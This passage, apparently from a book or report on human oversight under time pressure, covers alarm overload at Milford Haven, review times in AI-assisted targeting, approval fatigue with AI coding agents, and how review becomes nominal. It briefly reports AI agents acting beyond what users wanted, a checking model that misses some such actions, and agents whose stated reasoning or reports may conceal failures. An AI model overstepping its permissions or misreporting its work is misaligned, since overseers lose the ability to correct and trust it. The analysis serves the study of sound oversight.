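With 5-minute reviews and a load of 90 per cent, this gives 5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 45 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that a decision is useful only if it is made within 30 minutes of the item's arrival.

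| Load | Items per hour | Average wait | Decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes | 30% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes | 55% |
| 95% | 11.4 | 95 minutes | 74% |

Reviewed on its own, each of these items would leave an average of 25 minutes to spare, but at 90 per cent load more than half the decisions are late. Going from 9.6 to 11.4 items an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long.

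An organisation can shorten the wait without asking anyone to work faster. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait at 90 per cent load would fall from 45 minutes to about 22. On its own, having two reviewers share one queue instead of keeping a queue each would cut the wait from 45 minutes to about 21, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. Both reviewers would need to be able to review every item.

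Real queues differ from the model in two ways that matter for oversight. Items often arrive in bursts because they have a common cause, so a daily average is a poor guide to the load in the worst ten minutes. The formula also treats the time spent on each item as fixed, but reviewers who fall behind tend to spend less, so a team's queue may be empty because its members have started to skim.

### The Milford Haven explosion, 24 July 1994

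On a Sunday morning in 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down one unit after another until only the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was still running. The disturbance led to an explosion about five hours after it began.

The sequence appears in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the official investigation by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive:

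1. A valve at the outlet of a process vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open.
2. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full.
3. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas.
4. It filled the knock-out drum, a tank that catches liquid before the gas reaches the flare, and broke through into the outlet pipe, which failed.
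5. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud found a source of ignition roughly 110 metres away.

The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. Firefighters did so until Tuesday evening while cooling the neighbouring vessels.

According to *Alarm management*, a Human Factors 101 page by a former HSE inspector, the operators had received an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The system had 2,040 alarms and displayed most of them as high priority, though many were only informational. Several operators did not notice the liquid building up in the drum.

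The operators had five hours to decide whether to shut down the unit, which is a long time for a single decision. HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. But the operators had to find the evidence for a shutdown among thousands of messages, on screens that gave them no overview of the process.

Alarms were only one of the causes. The company had also maintained the valve and its instruments badly, and had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. With fewer alarms, the operators would still have seen the closed valve displayed as open, but they would have had a better chance of noticing that the drum was filling, which was inconsistent with an open valve.

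### How many alarms one operator can handle

The best-known limits come from EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment. Its guide to alarm systems, first published in 1999, recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in those ten minutes as hard to cope with, and predicts that operators will stop using the alarm system if there are more than 100.

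At Milford Haven, alarms in the last 11 minutes came at a rate of 250 every ten minutes. Even if the two operators had divided them evenly, each would have had 125 every ten minutes, more than twelve times the guideline.

Critics found the guideline for upsets arbitrary. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) defend it using an earlier study of videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator. The operators took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Research on mental workload suggests keeping people busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, so each alarm needs about one minute (49 seconds divided by 0.8). That allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

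By the same estimate, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven required about 225 minutes of work, and the two operators had 22 minutes between them, a load of about 10. Many of the alarms needed less than 49 seconds because they required no response, but an operator can't know this before reading them.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of work when some take much longer than others. If ten alarms arrive in 10 minutes, and seven take 49 seconds each while three take 3 minutes each to diagnose, they add up to almost 15 minutes of work. EEMUA acknowledges that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult to handle if several need a complex response.

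Reising and Montgomery compared the guideline with data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal operation. None stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 exceeded 100 in at least one. Two came close to staying below ten throughout, but they may simply not have had a serious upset during the study. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

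Across all the consoles in this study, operators received an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes. At 49 seconds per alarm, that is a load of about 19 per cent, which would have reassured a manager. But in a ten-minute period with 100 alarms, the load is more than 800 per cent.

The companies collected these figures in about 2001 to 2003. Plants have better software now, but the underlying faults have not disappeared. In an abstract published by EEMUA for a March 2026 seminar, British regulators wrote that their inspections often find alarms with inadequate priorities and operators who misread what an alarm means or are unsure how to respond.

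### Removing, ranking, grouping and suppressing alarms

Engineers have four main ways to bring the load down. Each can also hide something that an operator needs.

Removing alarms permanently is the simplest way to reduce the number of decisions. HSE holds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A signal that fails this test can go into a log instead. Many alarms can usually be removed. A 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten found that only 7 per cent of alarms led an operator to act.

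The other 93 per cent may still have been useful. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues point out in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that operators also use alarms to track what the process is doing. An operator who sees a familiar run of minor alarms knows that a pump has started normally. If engineers remove those alarms, they need to show the same information somewhere else, or the operator will have to go looking for it.

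When alarms are ranked, operators can see which to deal with first. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) recommends setting priorities by how serious the consequences would be and how little time is left to prevent them. It suggests that about 80 per cent of the alarms that occur should have low priority, 15 per cent the next level up and 5 per cent high priority.

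With that distribution, about 14 of Milford Haven's last 275 alarms would have been high priority. At 49 seconds each, handling them would have taken about half of the two operators' time. But ranking does not reduce the total number of alarms. When the load is above 1, operators never reach the bottom of the list, so an alarm wrongly ranked low has the same effect as no alarm. Operators would have had time for the drum only if someone had ranked its alarm correctly years earlier.

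Grouping combines several signals into one message. If a compressor stops, for instance, a single alarm can replace the separate alarms for pressure, flow and temperature that follow. This shortens the list and makes the event easier to understand. But if a second, unrelated fault produces one of the same signals, the operator may take it for part of the first.

Suppression keeps an alarm off the main display in conditions where it is irrelevant. When a plant shuts down, for example, low pressures and stopped pumps are expected, and the operator needs to hear only about a valve that has failed to close. The Directorate attaches conditions:

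- Operators must still be able to find suppressed alarms on more detailed displays.
- Engineers must document the rules, and operators must practise with them in every condition where they apply.
- Software must not suppress an alarm on the basis of an unreliable signal.

Milford Haven shows how hard the last condition can be to meet. The control system showed the outlet valve as open when it was not, and nobody knew. A rule that suppressed level alarms whenever the valve was shown as open would have removed a warning the operators needed. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring two independent signals before suppressing an important alarm.

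Operators can also suppress an alarm by hand, which engineers call shelving. The Directorate treats this as a last resort for nuisance alarms. It recommends recording who shelved the alarm, why and for how long, with an automatic reminder when the time is up. Without the reminder, the next shift may not know that the alarm is shelved.

Fewer alarms may not lead to better decisions. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita of an advanced display that cut the number of alarms by 80 per cent. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Sanquist and Fujita thought this might reflect more thorough diagnosis, while Stanton and colleagues suspected that operators were searching for information they had lost. The display also changed the colours, so neither explanation is certain.

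Reducing alarms changes both how fast messages arrive and what share of them matter, and Stanton and colleagues then tested these two effects separately. They had 45 people sort scrolling messages into targets and non-targets while doing a second task. Messages came every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other. The share of targets made no significant difference.

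Each of the nine combinations had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the share. None of the participants worked in a control room, and sorting a message takes far less thought than diagnosing a fault. The result does support spreading out messages that can wait. It doesn't count against removing useless alarms, because doing so also lowers the rate.

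After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, that there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and that the final protection of a plant should not depend on someone answering an alarm. The third recommendation is the most robust because it still protects the plant when the other two have failed. An automatic shutdown at a high liquid level would have worked no matter how many messages were on the screen.

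### Review time in AI-assisted targeting

The same limit applies to people who check military targets. Maven is a US military system that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite images, drone video and other data, and helps staff take them through the steps towards a strike. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises with about 20 people and matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

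The corps was aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing but review, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The comparison with 2003 does not show how many of the 2,000 people were checking targets and how many were copying information between systems. Automating the copying would save labour with little loss of oversight, but cutting the number of checkers would weaken oversight more.

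An officer in the corps told the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Manson, who has since written a book about Maven, says it provided capacity for 1,000 targets a day at first and 5,000 later.

| Review time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewer-hours for 5,000 targets |
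|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 28 |
| 45 seconds | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 417 |

Suppose each reviewer spends 80 per cent of an eight-hour shift reviewing targets. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would then take about 65 reviewers at 5 minutes a target, or five at 20 seconds. A military that announces a daily number of targets and the size of its staff has thus set an upper limit on the average review time, even if it did not choose one. The same constraint applies to planning software such as the DASH tools, whose 300 options per problem would take five hours to read at a minute each.

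These are minimum figures for a single check. In practice, an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all examine the same target, and each needs time.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 reached this tempo. US Central Command said its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his staff used AI tools to sift data and that people made the final decisions about what to strike. Neither statement gives the number of targets the software proposed or the time anyone spent on each. Staff had probably prepared many of the opening targets long before, so they may not have reviewed all of them that day.

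On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported that more than 150 people had died, many of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base.

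That reporting did not establish that AI helped choose the target. The error it describes could have happened either way, since software and people would both have used the same old record. A reviewer could have caught it only by comparing the record with something newer, such as a recent satellite image. If that comparison takes 4 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 67 reviewer-hours.

### Where the 20-second figure comes from

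The claim that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each target comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer said he had spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

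According to Abraham, the officers mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. A manual check of a sample had suggested that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Checking the person's sex would remove the women from that 10 per cent but leave every man the software had wrongly marked.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and army directives.

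The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own practice. It is not a measured average and does not cover every stage of approval for a strike. The army's reply describes what analysts must do but gives no review times, so it does not contradict the officer on that point. Time-stamped approval records could settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

The officer's numbers also suggest that volume was not the whole problem. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. At 5 minutes each, it would take just over four hours, which would fit into a shift with few other duties. If the account is right, the haste may have come from pressure to produce targets or from a belief that checking added nothing, and more reviewers would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

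### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents face a less deadly version of the same problem many times a day. An agent may need permission to edit a file, run a command or connect to a website. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a stream of such requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also have to judge each request against the agent's plan and earlier actions, so each one takes longer to review than a one-line prompt suggests.

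A few agents can generate enough approval requests to fill a person's day. If four agents each request approval every two minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the user spends all their time reviewing and has none left for other work, even though the agents were meant to save time.

Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users.

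| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets the agent act without asking | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the second set of figures as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step (in the loop) to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong (on the loop). This interpretation is plausible, but it also suits a company that sells agents. Experienced users may interrupt more because they pay closer attention, or because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. The figures do not show how many harmful actions beginners or experienced users missed.

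Anthropic's remedies resemble those for alarms. In 2025 it reported that confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area with preset limits on files and network access, cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. Auto mode, introduced in 2026, has a second AI model check actions and block those that seem dangerous, so most requests never reach the user.

Auto mode is a form of suppression and carries the same risk. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the checking model missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. To compare this with manual approval, an organisation would also need to know what share of such actions people miss when they click through the prompts themselves, which cannot be worked out from an approval rate of 93 per cent.

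### Signs that review has become nominal

A review is nominal when a person formally approves each item but would rarely stop a wrong one. Organisations can look for signs of this in their records, although each sign also has innocent explanations.

Approvals that come faster than anyone could read the material are the easiest to detect. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends recording how long operators take to accept alarms, and treats very short or very long times as an indication that they are not using the system as intended. Someone who approves a page of evidence after three seconds has not read it in that time, but may have read it earlier on another screen or recognised a routine case as quickly as Klein's fire commanders did. A slow approval is even weaker evidence of whether the reviewer read the material, since they may have been on the phone. An auditor can learn more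 by asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen approvals on the day they made them.

A very low refusal rate is a more ambiguous sign. If 1 per cent of items are wrong and a reviewer catches every one, the approval rate is 99 per cent. An auditor can interpret that rate only by comparing it with the true share of errors, which somebody has to estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample. If the estimate is 1 per cent, a careful reviewer has about a 5 per cent chance of being given no wrong items among 300, so 300 approvals in a row would be good grounds for suspicion. With 50 items the chance is about 60 per cent, so the auditor could conclude very little from an unbroken run of approvals.

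Reviewers who know that managers are watching the refusal rate can refuse a few items at random, so a rising rate does not prove improvement either.

An organisation can test reviewers more directly by planting items it knows to be wrong and counting how many they stop. A safeguard later in the process catches any they miss, so that nobody acts on them. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

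A test needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers miss 2 of 20, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer who misses a very subtle error may still be looking for errors, and one who catches an obvious error, such as a hospital on a list of military targets, may still miss an outdated record.

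Frequent planted errors also change the performance they are meant to measure. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in simulated luggage images. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who see a planted error every hour are likely to stay more alert than those who may wait months for a real one, so a good test score may overstate how well review works when no errors are planted.

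## Explanations that fit the time available

Reading an explanation takes up part of the time a reviewer has for a decision. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies of reading speed and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target, as one Israeli officer described, can read about 80 words but has no time left to check them.

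Designers can work out the maximum length of an explanation by first subtracting the time operators need for everything else. If an operator has 20 seconds, comparing a reading with a second instrument takes 8, and deciding and pressing a button take 4, then 8 seconds remain for reading. That is enough for 32 words at four words per second. People under stress may read more slowly, but operators can take in a familiar gauge faster than a sentence describing it.

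| Reading time | Words | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 | Tell a person what the machine is doing |
| 20 seconds | 80 | Give a few reasons, which the person needs further time to check |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | Set out the evidence for and against a conclusion |
| An hour | 14,400 | Take an investigator through a detailed record |

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. They had less than 15 seconds for each answer, enough to read about 59 words, and also had to consult a sample solution. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or focused on borderline cases. The study recorded what reviewers preferred,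 so we can't tell which approach catches the most errors.

### Three uses of an explanation

Operators can use an explanation to learn what the machine is doing or to judge whether it is right, and investigators can use one to account for its behaviour afterwards, but each use requires different information. When the Patriot battery misidentified the British Tornado in 2003, the crew could see from the words "anti-radiation missile" how the computer had classified the aircraft. To judge whether the classification was right, they needed to know which features had matched and how an ordinary aircraft could produce the same match. The board of inquiry later needed the full classification criteria and the reasons for choosing them.

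The crew had about a minute, so the board's material would have been useless to them that night. The label alone wasn't enough because it gave them nothing to compare with other evidence. A fluent paragraph defending the label could have been worse, since it would have taken time to read and might have made the crew more confident without helping them check anything.

### The escalation principle

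Operators need more explanation when something unexpected happens, which is also when they have the least time for it. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, call this the escalation principle. As a fault spreads through a system, it produces more data to interpret and more possible causes to consider. Operators also have to bring in specialists, inform colleagues and change plans. A computer meant to reduce this work adds to it if it needs attention at the same moment.

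Woods and Patterson illustrate the principle with a leak during a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. The controllers recognised a leak and had to decide whether to abort. They quickly calculated the leak rate, found it was below a limit set before the flight, and let the ascent continue.

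The controllers then told the flight director about the leak over a shared voice channel, and other teams learned of it by listening in. The team changed the order in which it would shut down the power units to learn more about the fault. Engineers and other specialists joined the work, and a series of meetings covered the effects on re-entry and on a planned docking with the Mir space station.

For the urgent decision, the controllers needed one number and the limit to compare it with. A complete account of the leak would have been more useful in the later meetings.

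Early diagnostic software generally did not make this distinction. It diagnosed a fault by itself, then produced an explanation of its reasoning. By then, operators were testing their own theories and dealing with the fault's effects. They had to stop watching the process to read the explanation and reconcile it with their other displays, so many ignored the software. The nuclear industry had already abandoned a similar attempt to automate diagnosis in the early 1980s.

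People who solve a problem together usually explain themselves as they go. Software could do the same by flagging a possibly faulty pump early, then adding evidence as it arrives. This spreads the reading over time, although frequent updates can interrupt the operator. Woods and Patterson based this principle on observations of real and simulated incidents, and did not measure how much any design would help.

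### Explaining the machine's limits in training

Operators have the most time to read explanations before an event. In training, they can spend an hour learning when a system tends to fail, and can ask questions about it. One lesson can also prepare them for many events. According to Woods and Patterson, on-call staff in mission control study the state of a mission in advance so that they can join in quickly if something goes wrong.

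Operators under pressure can use a warning about a system's limitations only if they can recognise when it applies. Knowing that the system is 95 per cent accurate does not help a crew judge the aircraft on their screen. A more useful warning is "The system can mistake a descending aircraft for a missile if the aircraft does not answer an identification request", which gives the crew two things to look for. Training can link that warning to an action, such as asking another unit what it sees.

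Training depends on memory, and a software update can make the lesson wrong. Operators also cannot know from training whether the machine has made the mistake this time, so they need some evidence during the event.

### Choosing what to show during an event

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, devised a way to calculate whether a piece of information is worth showing to flight controllers who monitored the space shuttle's engines. During an engine burn, the controllers might have to decide within seconds whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel, using crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and voltages.

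The computer already has all the sensor data, but the controller sees only part of it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out which action the controller would choose from the information already on the screen.
2. Work out which action the controller would choose after seeing the extra item.
3. Use all the available data to calculate the expected result of each action.
4. Subtract the first result from the second, allowing for the harm done while the controller reads the extra item.

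If the extra item would not change the action, it has no value for that decision and only causes delay.

In an invented example, all the data together give a 30 per cent chance of a propellant failure. Continuing the burn causes a loss of 100 if the failure is real and none otherwise, so the expected loss is 30. Stopping causes a loss of 20 either way. A controller who hasn't seen the tank pressures would continue, but one who has seen them would stop. Showing the pressures therefore reduces the expected loss by 10, before allowing for delay.

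Reading the pressures takes 10 seconds. If each second of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, the total loss is 5, and showing the pressures still has a net benefit of 5. If each second reduces it by 1.5, the loss is 15, and the controller would do better without seeing them. At that tempo, the designer might show only a recommendation to stop, or let the machine stop the burn within preset limits.

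Horvitz and Barry also describe Vista, a system that went into service at NASA's Mission Control in 1993. It listed possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected benefit. The prototype kept each engine system in the same place on the screen and enlarged the one that seemed to have a problem. Controllers could still call up any other data by hand. The designers judged that this combination worked well.

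The calculation needs estimates of how likely each fault is and how fast the harm grows, which engineers may not have for a new system. It also treats the computer's model as correct, so it gives a negative value to evidence that would lead a controller to reject the computer's top-ranked action, even when the computer is wrong. The shuttle models allowed for sensor failures but could not allow for faults that nobody had thought of. A designer who wants people to catch the computer's errors should reserve some space for independent evidence, whatever value the calculation gives it.

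### The US Navy's display experiments

The programme the US Navy began after the *Vincennes* disaster also produced a new display for officers defending a ship. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so an officer could see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, along with the assumptions behind each interpretation.

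Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) describe tests with eight pairs of experienced officers in simulated combat. With the new display, the officers took more of the defensive actions the situation called for and needed less discussion to establish basic facts. The display changed several things at once, so the tests don't show how much the panel of evidence contributed. The altitude plot may have been just as useful, since it let officers see a trend without reading reasons.

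In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested a simpler change. An algorithm dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening but left them on the screen. In a simulated air defence task, 27 experienced Navy users responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent faster with dimming than without it. The users still checked some of the dimmed aircraft instead of simply trusting the algorithm. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats.

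The users gained time without reading an explanation. They also had time to doubt the algorithm because they could check it at a glance. Hiding the aircraft would have made the screen even clearer, but checking the algorithm would have taken longer.

### AI advice under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how time pressure changes people's use of AI advice. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they applied written rules to its symptoms and chose one of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

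The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. A participant who copied every recommendation would therefore have scored 0.70. Each recommendation came with a short explanation that named an intermediate symptom, which participants could check against the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock that recommended at most 60 seconds per alien, while others had none. Some saw the AI's advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

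| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Matched flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No clock, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Clock, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Clock, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people with AI scored much higher than those without it. But when they saw the AI's advice first, they scored only slightly higher than they would have by copying it. They also followed more bad advice than without time pressure. Of 100 recommendations, about 40 would be flawed, and people would match about 24 of these under time pressure, compared with 16 without it.

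Under time pressure, asking people to answer first made them less likely to follow bad advice, but it added 14 seconds per alien. Average scores were about the same in both arrangements. The extra 14 seconds would be hard to justify if every mistake did as little harm as a lost point in the game. Where following bad advice could kill someone, how often people follow it matters more than the average score.

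In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without the clock. They did not accept significantly more flawed advice during the timed shifts, but people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it was removed. If reviewers behave the same way, an organisation that gives them more time after a busy period may also have to retrain them to use it.

People who matched flawed advice more often in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other group gained little from answering first. An organisation could use planted errors to identify reviewers who need to answer first, which is slower, but it should test this method on its own staff before relying on it.

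*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately examines time pressure before and after people see an AI's advice. Participants generally kept their first answer, but they followed the advice more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem before seeing the advice depended on the task.

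This seems to contradict the main result of Swaroop and colleagues, in which people in a hurry accepted more bad advice. The difference may be due to the order of events, since people short of time may stay with whatever answer they have first. In Cao's experiments that was their own answer, while in Swaroop's advice-first condition it was the AI's. Neither study tested this directly, and even Swaroop's participants who answered first gave answers matching flawed advice slightly more often under time pressure.

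### Whether the explanations themselves help

Swaroop and colleagues always gave the advice and the explanation together, so their results don't show what the explanation added. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a better idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI's help and without time pressure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than simply showing the AI's confidence.

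In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues describe five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

An explanation is therefore most likely to improve accuracy if it makes the AI's answer quicker to check. A highlighted route through a maze does this because a person can see where it hits a wall, but a paragraph explaining the AI's confidence in its route does not. Time pressure makes a quick check more valuable, but these maze experiments do not show that people in a hurry will do one.

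### How far the results apply to experts

The online participants were treating imaginary aliens, so they had no experience to draw on, and everything they needed was on the screen. Experts have knowledge that the machine may lack, and can sometimes recognise a bad recommendation without working through it. They also have more to lose from a mistake. But they may still rely too much on software that is usually right, especially outside their main field.

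*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. The experts were more inclined to accept the AI's estimate when it repeated an error they had already made. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found that AI improved experts' estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed larger.

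Experts can therefore also accept wrong advice, but the increase Swaroop found under time pressure may not apply to them. Twenty-eight people looking at images online are too few to settle this for emergency work. An organisation can get better evidence by testing its own staff with real displays. The test can compare advice alone with advice plus an explanation, at two speeds, and count missed errors as well as average accuracy.

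### A field case: emergency medical services

Ambulance crews work at several tempos in a single call, with perhaps ten quiet minutes on the way, a few frantic ones with the patient, and time afterwards to write a report. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States about where AI might help.

Fifteen of them worried that AI would disrupt their work or add to their mental load. Four thought that using it could take too long, especially if they had to verify its answers elsewhere. Almost all of the devices they use already occupy their eyes and hands, which they also need for the patient. Several said that under stress they fall back on their training, much as Klein's fire commanders acted on what they recognised.

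From the interviews, the researchers propose matching the AI's behaviour to the urgency of the call:

- In a critical call, such as a cardiac arrest, the AI records data but shows no prompts that need evaluating.
- In a call of medium urgency, help is available if the crew asks for it.
- In a minor call, the AI makes suggestions, which can also serve as training.

One proposal is for the AI to show the signs behind any assessment it gives. For example, it could report that high lactate, low blood pressure and fever are consistent with sepsis. A paramedic can read this in about three seconds and check the blood pressure on another device.

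The interviews support the rule against prompts in critical calls less clearly than the researchers suggest. Nearly all the uses clinicians proposed were for assessing and treating patients, including help with diagnosis and drug doses. The researchers also asked them to imagine a 100 per cent accurate AI, so they didn't have to allow time for checking it. No one in the study tested such a system on a real or simulated call.

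Software might also misjudge how urgent a situation is. The researchers suggest detecting urgency from the type of call, vital signs and conditions at the scene, but one clinician described calls for abdominal pain that turned out to be cardiac arrests. A crew would need to be able to silence the AI at once, and to ask it for help if it had gone quiet by mistake.

### Recording reasons for later review

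Hou and colleagues also recommend complete audit trails. A record made automatically during the event is better than a later account from memory. They cite an experiment in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps in a simulated cardiac case, but remembered less of the case afterwards.

The record should not rely on the machine's account of its reasons. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. An investigator also needs the system's input data, software version and settings, each action and its time, and what was on the operator's screen. They can then rerun the case with one input changed and see whether the machine still does the same thing.

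Reviewers who know how an event ended may judge the people involved unfairly, a problem that Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) discuss in *Behind Human Error*. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this effect by asking 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases. When the researchers changed the patient's injury from temporary to permanent but left the care the same, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An organisation can reduce this bias by telling reviewers the outcome only after they have judged the decision from what the operator could see at the time.

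### Whether a later explanation counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight broadly enough to include work done after a machine has acted. Someone harmed by the machine could reasonably object that explaining its action afterwards is not oversight, because nobody can stop the action by then. But the paper distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people can correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which they review many results and change the system to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example by requiring a hospital to retrain a model.

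A later explanation can therefore correct the next decision by leading an organisation to tighten preset limits, retrain a model, change a display or teach staff about a newly discovered weakness. If the action was reversible, the explanation may also help someone undo it, as when a bank unblocks a payment. It can't undo the shooting down of an aircraft or show that anyone had control over the shot. An organisation that reviews actions only afterwards should say that people oversee the rules, not the individual actions.

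Later review also has a time margin, because it has to change the system before the next similar event. This failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator had warned airlines about the sensor fault and told pilots how to respond. But the software change was still unfinished when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, more than four months after the warning. If a review finds a dangerous fault that will take longer to repair than the likely time to the next event, the organisation has to restrict the system or stop using it until the repair is ready.

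## When to pause and what a pause costs

An operator who stops to think may make a better choice but will make it later. Pausing pays if

loss avoided by a better choice > harm during the pause + added loss from acting too late

Each term is an expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The last term covers cases where the operator would have acted before the point of no return without the pause but fails to because of it.

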